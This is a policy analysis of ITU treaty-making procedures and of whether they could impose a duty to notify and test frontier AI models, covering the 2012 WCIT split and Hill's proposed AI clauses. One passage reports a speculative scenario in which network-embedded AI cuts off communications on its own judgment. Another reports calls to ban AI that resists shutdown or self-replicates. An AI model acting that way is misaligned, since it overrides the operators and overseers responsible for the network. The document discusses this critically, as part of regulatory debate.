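In 2017 the Council noted that no one objected in principle, and drew up conditions in case the Plenipotentiary Conference approved the role. ITU treaties would prevail in any conflict, the ITU could give up the role at any time, and it would be appointed for a limited period, such as four years. The Council also stressed that the ITU's acceptance would create no obligations for members that had not ratified the Protocol. UNIDROIT accepted the conditions, but pointed out that the Protocol might not be in force by 2022, when the first four-year term would end.

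The 2018 conference postponed the decision again. According to UNIDROIT (2021), despite strong support from the ITU secretariat, the ITU said it would reconsider in 2022 if UNIDROIT's side invited it again. By 2021, UNIDROIT was looking at other organisations for the role. UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Space Protocol* (2026) describes no role for the ITU. The Protocol is still not in force. It needs ten states, and by April 2026 only Paraguay had joined, in November 2024.

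UNIDROIT does not explain why the 2018 conference put off the decision, but the treaty's weakness was probably a large part of the reason. In 2018 four states had signed the Protocol and none had ratified it. The satellite industry, which was supposed to benefit, had been almost unanimously hostile. SpaceNews reported before the 2014 conference that large satellite operators, manufacturers, launch companies, insurers and financiers had all attacked it. ITU members were being asked to take on an unfamiliar job for a treaty with little support. It is harder to blame the ITU for the Protocol's failure, because a commission of government experts had full authority to act as provisional supervisor.

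An AI treaty could avoid this outcome if the host states wanted it, even with few other parties. The Council's 2017 conditions would also be a useful template, because they let members accept a role for the ITU without accepting the treaty that creates it. But a satellite registry was much closer to the ITU's normal work than an AI model registry would be, and seven years of discussion did not secure the ITU's agreement. Negotiators of an AI treaty would be wise to name a temporary secretariat that could start work without the ITU.

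### A timetable from Doha

Suppose that a government began work on the sample obligation as soon as the Doha conference closed on 27 November 2026. It wants to amend the Constitution so that the ITU's purposes include frontier AI models, and to put the duty to notify and test in the same amendment. If the next Plenipotentiary Conference opens in November 2030, the dates would be roughly these:

- **March 2030:** the proposal must reach the Secretary-General.
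- **May 2030:** the Secretary-General must publish it for all members.
- **November 2030:** two-thirds of the accredited delegations with a vote approve it.
- **1 January 2032:** it takes effect among the states that have ratified, if the conference leaves about as much time as it did in 2002.

A host state that ratified as slowly as Britain did after Marrakesh would join in about September 2045.

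The process would take longer if the amendment only widened the mandate and left the duty itself to a revision of the ITRs, because another conference would have to follow. If that conference met in late 2032, the revision might take effect on 1 January 2034, and signatories that stayed silent would become fully bound on 1 January 2037.

In late 2026, AI developers were releasing new leading models several times a year. Even at three a year, about 15 more would appear between the end of the Doha conference and 1 January 2032. The rate may well change, but tests that delegates wrote into a treaty in 2030 would probably be out of date before anyone had to use them.

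Members could adopt an amendment somewhat faster by calling an extraordinary Plenipotentiary Conference with a restricted agenda. Article 8 of the Constitution allows this if two-thirds of the member states (130 of 194) request it or approve a proposal from the Council. A request in 2027 might lead to a vote in 2028 and an amendment in force by 2030. Two-thirds of members would support such a conference only if they already agreed that AI was urgent and that the ITU was the right place to deal with it.

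The Convention also lets the Council, with the agreement of a majority of member states, provisionally resolve questions that the treaties do not cover and that cannot wait for the next conference. This power seems designed to fill gaps in the ITU's existing work. A supporter might still cite it to set up a temporary AI register, but a provisional Council decision would be a poor basis for imposing a new duty on a state that objected.

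Putting only the duty to notify and test in the treaty, and letting a smaller body update the tests and the definition of a frontier model, might help more than speeding up the conference. The Radio Regulations Board already approves detailed Rules of Procedure, including technical criteria, and sends persistent disagreements to the next radio conference. An AI board with similar powers could revise its criteria every few months. But the initial consent of the United States and China would be harder to get, because they would have to accept in advance that an international board could change which of their models needed testing.

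## How do ITU conferences decide, and how can a state opt out?

ITU rules let conferences decide by majority vote, but delegates almost never vote on treaty text. They negotiate until no delegation is still formally objecting, which diplomats call consensus. A government that dislikes the result can still refuse all or part of it.

### One vote each

Under the ITU Constitution, Vanuatu's vote counts as much as China's. States fairly often have no vote because they are behind on their contributions or have not joined the founding treaties. At the time of the 2012 treaty conference, 17 of the 193 members could not vote, according to the ITU's guide to conference procedure, *What's the difference between types of texts?*

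The ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union* set out how voting works. A conference can discuss a proposal only if at least one other delegation supports it. For a decision to be valid, more than half of the accredited delegations with a vote must be present or represented. An ordinary proposal passes if more than half of the delegations voting yes or no are in favor. Abstentions don't count toward that majority, but if they exceed half of all votes cast, the conference postpones the matter to a later meeting.

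Members do vote routinely in elections, by secret ballot. In Doha, Pham reported, Doreen Bogdan-Martin won 164 of 173 votes. She needed 87 and had the backing of the United States. Her wide support is weak evidence of what governments would accept on AI, because electing an official imposes no duties on them.

### How a chair finds consensus

Grace Koh, who led the US delegation to the 2019 radio conference, told a US Senate subcommittee that delegates usually treat a vote as a sign that diplomacy has failed (Koh 2026, *Written Testimony of Grace Koh*). They work mostly in small drafting groups, each on one part of the agenda. According to the ITU guide, they put square brackets around disputed wording so they can move on to the rest, and remove the brackets once they agree.

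If a working group cannot agree, the dispute goes to the committee's leadership, and the hardest disputes go to the conference chair. The chair works with a Steering Committee whose vice-chairs typically come from the six main regional groups. Chairs often call informal consultations, where Koh found that delegates spoke more candidly and compromised faster. They can also "sound out the room", testing opinion without a formal vote. Agreed text then goes through two readings in the plenary, and any delegation can still object at either one.

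Governments with larger delegations have more influence over this process, even though all votes are equal. The United States sent 167 people to the 2019 conference and China sent 183. A country with three delegates can't sit in every drafting group, so it depends heavily on its regional group. Regional groups arrive with common positions, and some represent dozens of governments.

States settle some disputes outside the meeting rooms. Koh describes how the United States, the host country and moderate Arab governments have used quiet diplomacy to handle disagreements over Palestinian participation. They usually reach a compromise that acknowledges Palestinian concerns and lets the technical work continue. A dispute between the United States and China over AI would probably need similar diplomacy, with much more at stake for both.

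The radio conferences have a strong record of reaching consensus. In 2012, delegates agreed on all technical matters after an overnight debate, according to the ITU. After the 2015 conference, François Rancy, the director of the Radiocommunication Bureau, said that delegates had produced 500 pages of complex regulations "without a single vote" (ARRL's *It's a Wrap WRC-15 Concludes in Geneva*). Gibson reported that the chair of the Doha conference also said its strategic decisions were reached by consensus.

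Some of what delegates agree on is left out of the treaty. The 2023 radio conference recorded some decisions only in the minutes of its plenary meetings, and the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau later collected them in a letter to governments, *WRC-23 decisions included in the Minutes of Plenary meetings* (2024). Governments sign the Final Acts, not the minutes, so an understanding on AI recorded only in the minutes would be a weak basis for a new duty.

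### What brings on a vote

Any delegation can try to force a vote by moving to close the debate. Under the ITU rules, one delegate may speak for the motion and two against, and then the conference votes on it. If the motion passes, the chair must immediately call a vote on the proposal itself. Delegates vote by show of hands unless two delegations ask for a roll call or five ask for a secret ballot. As of 2012, no ITU conference had held a roll-call vote.

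The best-known recent vote on treaty text took place at the 2012 conference in Dubai. Iran called for a vote, and delegates adopted an African proposal by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions, according to *ITUの会議規則* (津川, 2014), a Japanese article on the ITU's conference rules. The 77 governments in favor were about 40% of the ITU's members.

Such votes are rare at radio conferences. Koh gives four reasons: interference is a physical reality, the results have treaty status, conferences are years apart, and delegates link different agenda items. Without an agreement, many countries are harmed, and none can be sure which will be harmed most.

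Only some of these reasons would apply to AI. An AI treaty would have the same legal status, and its supporters might also have to wait years for another chance. Delegates could offer concessions on other items in return for support. But even the most powerful countries benefit from a radio agreement, because without one their own satellites and aircraft suffer interference. A host state that blocked an AI agreement would keep its models and its freedom to develop them. It might still want an agreement to restrain the other host state, but that would be a reason to negotiate with one government rather than 193.

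### Footnotes and reservations

The mildest way to opt out is a country footnote. The frequency table in the Radio Regulations has many footnotes that apply only in the countries they name. For example, if the table allocates a band to satellites, a footnote might let Norway and Sweden use it for fixed radio links as well, or replace the satellite allocation in those countries. The footnote is part of the treaty, so the other delegations have to agree to it, and they normally agree only if no affected country objects.

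Delegates could write footnotes to AI rules too. For example, one might set a higher reporting threshold for models developed in China. Other states would at least know exactly what they were giving up, and could refuse.

A government can make a reservation, which formally excludes or limits the effect of part of a treaty on itself, without other states' agreement. Governments also make declarations, which may only explain how they read a text or what they might do later. Whether a statement is a reservation or a declaration depends on its effect, whatever the government calls it. Both are very common at the ITU. In the Final Acts of the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference, the numbered statements run to at least 88, and the index lists Sweden beside five of them (ITU, 2022).

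When the United States signed the Final Acts of the 2015 radio conference, it declared that it "shall not be deemed to have consented to be bound" by the revisions without specific notification (ITU). It also kept the right to add reservations when it ratified the revisions. The declaration should prevent the United States from becoming bound if it stays silent for 36 months, although someone could argue that it is too general to count as a reservation.

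Despite its declaration, the United States had to follow the 2015 rules provisionally unless it had also opposed provisional application when it signed, though it could still reject the rules later. According to Koh, the United States typically signs with reservations or declarations to keep its commitments compatible with domestic law, and has long supported the substance of the Radio Regulations. Such a statement therefore does not show that it dislikes a particular rule. However, the practice means that an American signature on AI rules might commit the country to much less than it appeared to.

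Uruguay made a different statement in 2003. It reserved the right "to take any action it considers necessary to safeguard its interests" if other members broke the rules, or if their reservations harmed its sovereign rights or its telecommunication services (ITU, 2003). This passage excluded no provision, so Uruguay's duties stayed the same when it signed. At most, Uruguay was warning other governments that it might respond to a breach, and general international law would still limit its response.

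### Refusing to sign, or signing and stopping there

A state can refuse to sign a revision of the Administrative Regulations without leaving the ITU, and it can accept the revision at any later time by notifying the Secretary-General. Until then, the version it accepted before still applies.

A state can safely stay out of an amendment to the Constitution by signing it without ratifying it. Until the state decides whether to ratify, general treaty law requires only that it not defeat the amendment's purpose. But if a state signs a revision of the Administrative Regulations and then stays silent, it is eventually treated as having consented. A government that wants to avoid a revision should therefore either not sign it or attach a statement when signing.

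Outsiders can easily read too much into a missing signature. At each of the last three treaty conferences, some of the members that attended did not sign:

| Conference | Members attending | Members signing | Attended but did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenipotentiary, Bucharest 2022 | 183 | 157 | 26 |
| Radio, Dubai 2023 | 163 | 151 | 12 |
| Plenipotentiary, Doha 2026 | 179 | 158 | 21 |

The Bucharest figures come from the ITU and the Doha figures from CircleID. The ITU's *World Radiocommunication Conference 2023 (WRC-23)* gives the attendance for Dubai. The ITU's *Minutes of the Fifteenth and Last Plenary Meeting* (2024) list the Dubai signatories, who included the United States, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

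Opposition is only one possible reason for the missing signatures. In Dubai, the secretariat invited delegations to sign only if they had the right to vote and their credentials were in order. A country that had lost its vote because of arrears could therefore attend all four weeks and support the outcome but be unable to sign. Other delegations may have left early or been waiting for instructions.

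Not signing probably had even less effect in Doha, because members do not seem to have amended the treaties there. A government that skipped the signing ceremony has the same Secretary-General and the same Resolution on AI as every other member. Not signing a revision of the Administrative Regulations would matter much more, because the state would not have to apply the new rules even provisionally.

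### Could 179 delegations adopt the sample obligation?

Suppose a conference with the same attendance as Doha considered the duty to notify and test frontier models, all 179 delegations could vote, and members had already dealt with the limits of the ITU's mandate.

| Text that would contain the duty | Yes votes needed if nobody abstains | Fewest yes votes needed if all 179 are present and 89 abstain |
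|---|---|---|
| Constitution | 120 | 120 |
| Convention | 90 | 90 |
| Administrative Regulations | 90 | 46 |

Abstentions do not change the number of votes required in the first two rows. Sixty delegations could block an amendment to the Constitution by voting no, abstaining or staying out of the room, so the United States and China would need 58 others to join them.

A revision of the Administrative Regulations is much easier to adopt. With 89 abstentions, 90 delegations would decide, and 46 votes would be a majority. If only the quorum of 90 delegations attended and 45 abstained, 23 votes could be enough. Delegations that refuse to take part in voting count toward the quorum but not as abstaining, so the number of votes needed could in theory fall further. In practice, a conference chair would be very unlikely to let a major treaty rule pass this way, and most of the absent delegations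 would hurry back to vote.

A rule adopted by these majorities could still cover few frontier models. Suppose 178 delegations voted for a revision of the Administrative Regulations and the United States signed with a reservation that excluded the testing duty. The treaty would then require American developers to report their models but not to test them. If the reservation covered both duties, the treaty would require nothing of them. If China also excluded both duties, the rule would be in force for the remaining 177 governments but would apply to very few frontier models.

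A reservation by one host state could also lead the other to withhold its support from the treaty. Under general treaty law, reservations are normally reciprocal, so if the United States excluded the duty to notify, China could refuse to perform that duty toward the United States. Reciprocity works for a promise between two countries, such as a landing right for aircraft, but it works badly if every state sends its notices to one register, because China could not easily notify everyone except the United States. China's simplest response would be to enter the same reservation.

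A narrower reservation would do less damage. If the United States excluded only models that its armed forces use, the rule might still cover most commercial releases. Other governments would also have a written statement of what the United States had refused, and could press it to withdraw the reservation.

### Is consensus worth the cost?

The main argument for consensus is that governments are more likely to follow rules they have agreed to. Koh argues that lasting spectrum rules depend on broad support rather than narrow majorities. This claim rests on Koh's experience as a negotiator rather than on measurement, but it fits the ITU's legal structure, in which an outvoted government can withhold its consent. At the close of the 2023 radio conference, the US delegate called for a review of working methods and asked for "consensus-based decision-making", according to the ITU minutes. The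 United States would presumably insist on consensus for AI rules too.

Seeking consensus lets a few governments weaken or block a text. In Bucharest in 2022, Brazil's delegate said that he was "deeply concerned by the lack of consensus" on promoting gender equality, which had been a crucial point for his country (ITU). At the 2019 radio conference, many delegations supported a declaration on women's participation, but others questioned whether it belonged at a technical conference. The declaration remained voluntary and outside the treaty. Mandatory tests for frontier models would place a far greater burden on the governments that objected to them, so those governments would push hard to change "shall" to "should".

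Consensus adds little to the power of the United States and China, since either could refuse the finished treaty anyway. Other governments are probably better off hearing their objections while the text can still be changed. The veto is harder to justify for the other members, any of which could hold up an agreement on AI to win a concession on something else. Negotiators could reduce this risk by settling the main terms between the United States and China before the conference opened. The ITU would then mostly be endorsing their deal, though its members could still extend it to countries where developers might move.

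## Why did the 2012 attempt to widen an ITU treaty split the membership, and what has followed?

In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), and 55 of the 144 eligible delegations declined to sign the revised treaty. The ITRs have existed in two versions ever since. Members have spent ten years discussing whether to revise them again, and one participant has proposed adding rules on AI. The Dubai conference is probably the closest precedent for an ITU treaty on a new technology that the United States does not want the ITU to regulate.

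### What the 1988 treaty did

Governments adopted the first ITRs in Melbourne in 1988, when most countries had a single telephone company, usually owned by the state. The treaty set out how these companies should cooperate on international calls and share the revenue.

Operators usually settled payments for international calls through the accounting rate, a price per minute that two operators agreed for the traffic between them. The operator in the caller's country normally paid half of it to the operator that completed the call. If an American and a Kenyan operator set a rate of $1, and Americans called Kenya for 10 million more minutes in a year than Kenyans called the United States, the American operator would owe the Kenyan one $5 million. In the 1990s American companies paid out billions of dollars a year more than they received, and some poorer countries relied heavily on the income.

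Article 9 let members and their operators make "special arrangements" outside the ordinary rules. Hill, a consultancy run by the former ITU official Richard Hill, is an ITU Sector Member. In a statement annexed to ITU's *Report of the Sixth Meeting of the Expert Group* (2026), it argues that the article removed restrictions that could have held back the internet. Canada had argued that the ITRs were not responsible for the worldwide success of telecommunication services. Both could be right, since a treaty can remove an obstacle to growth without causing the growth.

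The United States used to defend the 1988 text. In March 2008, according to Hill's statement, it told an ITU group that American carriers regularly referred to the ITRs in their contracts, and that removing them could cause "unnecessary uncertainty and confusion". It was also already arguing against changing the treaty, as it did in 2012.

By 2012, competition and internet calling had cut into accounting-rate income, and private companies had replaced many state monopolies. Developing countries wanted to recover some lost revenue. Various governments wanted rules on fraud, spam, roaming prices and network security. Some, notably Russia, also wanted more government control over the internet. ICANN, a non-profit in California, ran the internet's naming system under a contract with the US government.

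### Twelve days in Dubai

The World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT) ran from 3 to 14 December 2012. Beforehand, Hamadoun Touré, then the ITU's Secretary-General, had assured governments that they would decide by consensus and that the conference was not about internet governance. Several proposals made the second assurance hard to believe:

- **Payment.** ETNO, an association of European telephone companies, had suggested that the network sending internet traffic should pay the network receiving it. Video services such as YouTube might then have had to pay to reach their viewers. Some African and Arab governments supported similar ideas.
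- **Coverage.** African states wanted the treaty to set rules for "Member States and Operating Agencies". A critique of their draft, in KICTANet's *Africa Common Proposals* (2012), objected that this changed whom the treaty governed, because the 1988 text applied to "administrations", meaning public bodies. This overstated the change, as a footnote in the 1988 treaty already extended the word to recognised private operators. But "operating agencies" is a broader term, and the United States feared that it could include internet companies and private networks.
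- **Security and spam.** African, Arab and ex-Soviet states wanted new articles on both. Opponents answered that governments could use them to justify inspecting or blocking messages.
- **Internet governance.** Russia proposed giving all governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. A related draft from Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others leaked during the conference, and its sponsors withdrew it on 10 December.

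On 5 December the US House of Representatives voted 397 to 0 for a resolution opposing government control of the internet, which left the American delegation little room to compromise.

The conference's chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, tried to keep the internet out of the treaty by addressing it in a separate Resolution. Resolution 3 invited governments to discuss internet policy at the ITU and instructed the Secretary-General to help the ITU play an active role. Well after midnight on 13 December, Al Ghanim asked delegations to raise their nameplates if they supported the draft. He saw a majority and treated the Resolution as adopted. When Spain asked whether this had been a vote, Al Ghanim said it had not.

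The final dispute was about the preamble. Delegates had accepted a sentence committing governments to apply the treaty in line with their human rights obligations. African states then proposed adding that *member states* have a right of access to international telecommunication services. Supporters complained that sanctions had cut some countries off from services available to others. Iran called for a vote on the evening of 13 December, and the proposal passed by 77 votes to 33.

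Terry Kramer, the head of the US delegation, then announced that the United States could not sign. Britain and Canada took the same position. On 14 December, 89 delegations signed, including China, Russia, Brazil, Nigeria, South Korea and Mexico. Most of the EU, Australia, Japan, India and Kenya were among the 55 that did not. Some of these governments, such as India, wanted to consult at home first, so not all 55 were firm opponents.

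Under the tacit consent rule, any signatory that was still silent on 1 January 2018 should have become fully bound by the 2012 version. The United States still applies the 1988 version, so China is the only one of the two main host states for frontier AI that has accepted the newer text. The 1988 version still governs between the two countries.

### Why did so many governments refuse?

The text that delegates adopted was much milder than the proposals they had started with:

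| Subject | What governments accepted in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Content (Article 1) | The treaty does not deal with the content of telecommunications |
| Network security (Article 6) | They must "endeavour to ensure" the security and robustness of international networks |
| Spam (Article 7) | They "should endeavour" to stop unsolicited bulk messages from spreading |
| Payment (Article 8) | Operators may use commercial agreements or accounting rates, subject to national law |
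| Internet (Resolution 3, not part of the treaty) | An invitation to discuss internet policy at the ITU |

The US delegation said that the treaty threatened an open internet, but the articles appear to pose little threat. They do not mention the internet, they exclude the content of communications, and those on security and spam call on governments only to make an effort. A government could still cite the spam article to justify filtering messages, since a network has to examine messages to some degree to identify spam. But Article 34 of the ITU Constitution already gives governments a far more explicit basis for blocking messages.

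Resolution 3 gives the argument more support. It affirms that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance, and it brings the subject into ITU meetings. The United States had accepted almost the same wording at a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, but the wording seems more ambitious in a resolution that gives the ITU work to do.

The argument is stronger as a prediction of what governments would ask for next. Hill later proposed replacing the short security article with 19 commitments, which appear in an annex to ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026). This shows how easily a mild article can become the starting point for a detailed one. But many of the 19 would restrain governments rather than internet users, such as by barring states from hacking journalists' accounts or requiring backdoors in commercial software.

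Commercial interest explains the campaign before the conference better than it explains the refusal to sign at the end. American internet companies had good reason to fear having to pay foreign networks, and Google campaigned publicly against the proposals. But ETNO's proposal for such payments did not get into the treaty, and Article 8 lets operators make their own commercial agreements. By 13 December, these companies had won the point that mattered most to their income. Some doubt remained about which companies the treaty covered. Delegates settled on the term "authorized operating agencies", meaning operators that a government has authorised or recognised to provide international telecommunication services to the public. The term probably excludes search engines but covers some internet providers.

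The procedure made things worse. Touré had promised consensus, but delegates raised their nameplates in what may have been a vote, then held a formal vote the next evening. The United States announced its refusal soon afterward, which suggests that the formal vote finally prompted it. But Kramer's reasons were mostly about substance, including spam, security and the internet. Only 33 delegations voted against the preamble, so at least 22 of the 55 that declined to sign had not opposed it in the vote.

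Defenders of the treaty argue that its opponents misread a harmless text. The wording mostly supports them, and governments with specific objections could have signed with reservations. Refusing was not necessarily a mistake, though, because the treaty required so little that governments lost little by staying out. The sentence on access for member states may be less harmless than it looks, since it could have given sanctioned countries a new argument against the United States.

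I think distrust was the main cause of the split. Governments that feared a larger ITU role in the internet were judging the proposals from the first week as much as the text in front of them, and the vote gave them little reason to expect restraint later. Supporters of an ITU treaty on AI would face the same problem even with a very modest draft. If some governments had first asked for ITU control over frontier models, the United States would be unlikely to judge a compromise only on its wording.

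### Three expert groups and no consensus

In Resolution 4, the Dubai delegates described the ITRs as "high-level guiding principles that should not require frequent amendment", but added that a fast-moving sector might need periodic reviews. Reviews have since run under Resolution 146 of the Plenipotentiary Conference, which members had weakened by the time of the most recent review. The 2018 version was titled *Periodic review and revision of the International Telecommunication Regulations*, and members dropped "revision" from the title in 2022.

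The ITU Council has set up three expert groups, all open to every member state and Sector Member:

| Years | Chair | Meetings | Contributions from members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Fernando Borjón (Mexico) | 4 | 42 |
| 2019–2022 | Lwando Bbuku (Zambia) | 6 | 50 |
| 2023–2026 | Shahira Selim (Egypt) | 6 | 49 at the first five |

The United States' *Final Observations for the 6th Meeting of the EG-ITRs* (2026) says that interest had stayed about the same for ten years while fewer participants were contributing. By its count, 21 of the latest group's 49 papers came from a single Sector Member, which the list of documents shows to be Hill. The United States also complained that 23 of the 49 papers dealt with administrative matters such as the work plan.

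These figures are accurate but limited, and the United States had an interest in making the group look pointless. It also asked for a full account of the cost of the six meetings. Some members agreed that this would help decide the group's future, while others thought money was a matter for the Council or the Doha conference.

The last group submitted its final report on 18 March 2026. Members disagreed even about whether having two versions of the treaty is a problem. Some saw no practical difficulty, because general treaty law determines which version applies between any two countries. Others wanted a single text for everyone, as with the Radio Regulations, and thought two versions made the ITU look bad.

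Members also disagreed about whether the group could go through the treaty provision by provision. Its instructions were to "continue to review" the ITRs, including new trends, data on how operators use them and the relevance of high-level principles. It seems hard to review a treaty properly without discussing its provisions, but doing so brings members close to drafting a revision, which is presumably why opponents objected.

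### Do operators still use the ITRs?

This should have been a factual question, and members did try to answer it with surveys. They got opposite results.

One set of members surveyed operators in their region and found none that used the ITRs. They also found no case in which the two versions had caused trouble for the industry. The final report does not name the region, but it lists a paper on the use of the ITRs in Europe from eight European governments, including the Czech Republic, Sweden and Britain.

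A second survey found that operators did apply the treaty. It almost certainly came from Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a mostly ex-Soviet group of communications authorities. According to ITU, some commercial contracts in the region refer directly to the ITRs and related ITU standards, while others apply the provisions indirectly. Several agreements between governments there also cite the treaty.

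I think both results could be correct. Operators in the RCC region may have kept older forms of contract that European companies replaced with ordinary commercial terms. The two sides may also have counted different things. A contract can agree with a treaty that its drafters never read, so "indirect" use is weak evidence. But a European company might also benefit from the treaty without citing it. Some members argued roughly this, saying that operators rely on the ITRs to avoid having to use accounting rates.

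The final report gives no sample sizes or response rates, so its findings are inconclusive. Even the European result would show only that companies can stop relying on a treaty when the market gives them something better. It would not prove that an ITU treaty on another subject would be useless.

### Four options and a plan to go ahead without the rest

Some members listed four possible ways forward:

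1. Suspend discussion of the ITRs, because there is no consensus on how to proceed.
2. Suspend discussion until there is a consensus.
3. Set up another expert group to look for one.
4. Hold a WCIT to revise, streamline or, if appropriate, abolish the ITRs.

The group reached no consensus on these options either. In its *Proposed Revisions to the Draft Final Report* (2025), the United States argued that the lack of consensus was the only overall conclusion the group could draw, and a valuable one. The RCC's account, *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026), is more optimistic. It calls the options "recommendations" and leaves out the first one.

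The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC) wants another World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT) to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs). In a statement annexed to the final report, it argues that the countries blocking revision have written their own regional technology treaties, which are closed to outsiders, while many developing countries have nothing similar. It says the ITU's founding treaties and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allow willing governments to improve the ITRs while others keep the 1988 version. The RCC suggests holding the conference in whichever country hosts the ITU's standardization assembly in 2028.

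The legal argument is largely right about the result, since the 2012 treaty already exists side by side with the earlier version. It is less convincing about how to begin the process, because only the Plenipotentiary Conference can call a World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT). Supporters would need a majority there, and other members would have to share the cost of a conference they did not want.

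For AI, the bigger problem is which states would be willing to take part. A revision among interested states makes some sense for telephone roaming, where two neighbouring countries benefit as soon as both apply the rule. The sample obligation would achieve little without the host states. Under the RCC's plan, no state could veto the text, but the host states could still refuse to be bound by it.

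### Hill's clauses on AI

In December 2023, before the expert group's second meeting, Hill (2023) made the case in *Use of AI in International Telecommunication Services* for adding a fully drafted set of AI duties to an ITU treaty. The clauses would go into Article 3.3 of the 2012 ITRs, which covers how operators choose routes for international traffic. Hill considers the article's current text obsolete.

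A new first clause would require states to ensure that people can dial every international number the ITU has assigned. The other three are about AI:

| Subject | Proposed duty | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Make clear when something is AI-produced, and disclose training data and model architectures | States "shall endeavour to ensure" |
| Accountability | Builders of AI systems answer for the outputs | States "shall ensure" |
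| Human control | AI systems do not have "full autonomous control" of critical systems or infrastructure | States "shall ensure" |

All three apply only to AI systems "used for the international telecommunication network". Hill had started with more general principles. He described an "emerging consensus" that AI systems should be transparent, that their builders should be accountable and that AI should not fully control critical infrastructure. The added phrase turns these principles into telecommunications rules and probably brings most of their content within the ITU's mandate.

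Hill's main worry was that AI could enter networks unnoticed, through an operating system that network operators already use. The AI might, for example, decide to cut off communications because they contribute to global warming or because disinformation causes political unrest. Hill wrote this shortly after the leadership crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, and suggested that Microsoft had in effect gained control of the company, which was an exaggeration. The two examples of AI cutting off communications are quite speculative, but the general concern is reasonable, since a network operator should know which software can shut its network down.

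A second argument was that international rules might not cost operators in Europe much more, since they would have to meet the same conditions anyway under the European Union's newly agreed AI Act. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, and requires transparency and human oversight for such systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, so operators have little experience with them yet.

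Suppose a Kenyan operator uses an agent built on an American frontier model to reroute traffic when an undersea cable breaks. Under Hill's clauses, governments would have to try to get the model's training data and architecture disclosed. The developer would be accountable for the agent's bad routing decisions, and the agent could not have full control of the network. None of these requirements would apply if a drug company used the same model to design molecules.

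The clauses therefore cover a narrow range of uses, but a duty to disclose training data and model architectures would be a bigger demand than the sample obligation to report that a model exists and test it. Frontier developers usually keep this information secret, and some might stop selling to telephone companies to avoid disclosing it.

There are also several gaps in the drafting:

- The transparency clause does not specify who should receive the training data. Giving it to a regulator in confidence is very different from publishing it.
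- "Something" AI-produced could mean a network instruction or a message that a customer sends. The second would be difficult to reconcile with Article 1 of the 2012 ITRs, which excludes content.
- Builders of AI systems are usually not operating agencies. Kenya could refuse to let its operators use an American model, but only the United States could easily make the developer comply.
- "Full autonomous control" has no definition. An agent that makes every decision while an engineer watches a screen might satisfy the clause.
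- None of the clauses provides for notifying models, testing them or checking whether governments comply.

Hill describes them as provisions "along the following lines", so judging them as a finished treaty would be unfair. But the gaps are in the parts that would determine whether the duties had any effect.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In *Call for AI Red Lines*, Hill (2025) repeated the clauses in October 2025 and linked them to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal issued the month before. More than 300 prominent people had signed the appeal, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear limits for AI, with strong enforcement. Governments had not agreed on such limits when the Doha conference closed.

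Hill considers the ITR clauses consistent with the limits that the Call gives as examples, but the two overlap only slightly. The Call suggests banning AI that deceives people into thinking they are talking to a human, which is close to Hill's idea of making AI output recognisable. It also suggests banning the development of systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. Hill would limit how much control an AI system has over a network, which might help people intervene there but would not stop anyone from developing such a system. Nothing in Hill's text corresponds to another of the Call's examples, a ban on AI that copies or significantly improves itself without human authorisation.

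The Call is therefore good evidence that many prominent people want binding rules on AI, but it gives little reason to think they want those rules in a telecommunications treaty.

Members discussed the paper at the expert group's last meeting, on 19 January 2026. According to ITU, some supported it and wanted the final report to mention its proposal. They argued that AI is increasingly part of routing and traffic management, with effects across borders. Others replied that the paper was outside the group's terms of reference and that the Call does not mention the ITRs. The group "noted" the paper, which creates no commitments.

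The objection is stronger against the Call than against the clauses. The terms of reference explicitly allowed the group to consider emerging issues that might affect the ITRs, and AI in telephone networks seems an obvious example. A ban on developing certain AI systems anywhere in the world is much less closely related to the ITRs.

The final report lists AI among about twenty new issues that some members want the ITRs to cover. The clauses appear only in an annex, as a statement by Hill. The United States had opposed attaching the full provision-by-provision review, arguing that it represented one contributor's views and not those of "some members". The group kept the review but attributed it to Hill.

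Some of the objections would apply to any AI rule in the ITRs, however well drafted. Several members saw a "fundamental incompatibility" between an inflexible treaty and technologies that change quickly. Hill's human-control clause partly avoids this problem because it names no model or technical threshold that could go out of date. But without such details, governments would have to work out later what the clause means.

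As a Sector Member, Hill also has no vote, and the list of documents shows no government as co-author of either AI paper. Unless a member state sponsors the clauses, they have no clear way into a treaty negotiation.

### What did Doha decide about Resolution 146?

Some of the proposals that members brought to Doha would have reopened treaty negotiations, while others would have ended the review. The RCC had already said it preferred a new WCIT. The Internet Society objected to a new WCIT partly because it risked a repeat of 2012.

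A group of African countries filed an amendment to Resolution 146 on 7 November 2026, two days before the conference opened, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The deadline for contributions was 19 October, though the conference can accept late ones. The amendment concerned how members review the ITRs and would not itself have changed the treaty.

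The public record does not show which side won. The ITU's closing announcement does not explain how delegates resolved the dispute, as CircleID reported the day after the conference, and the provisional Final Acts are not open to the public. The omission is some evidence that members did not call a new WCIT, since the first one since 2012 would be major news. It is much weaker evidence about whether they ended the review or set up a fourth expert group.

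In the 2022 version of ITU's *Resolution 146*, members resolved to keep considering the ITRs, but their specific instructions were to reconvene an expert group and send its report to the 2026 conference. The group has now done this. If delegates could not agree on any change to the Resolution, members would still have a general commitment to consider the treaty, but no clear instruction to hold more meetings.

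Hill, or a government that liked the clauses, could submit them again to a fourth group, but the group could not adopt them. If the Doha conference did not call a WCIT, the next regular opportunity to call one is the 2030 Plenipotentiary Conference, which is too late for the 2028 meeting the RCC wanted.

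## Could the ITU's frequency register serve as a model for registering AI systems?

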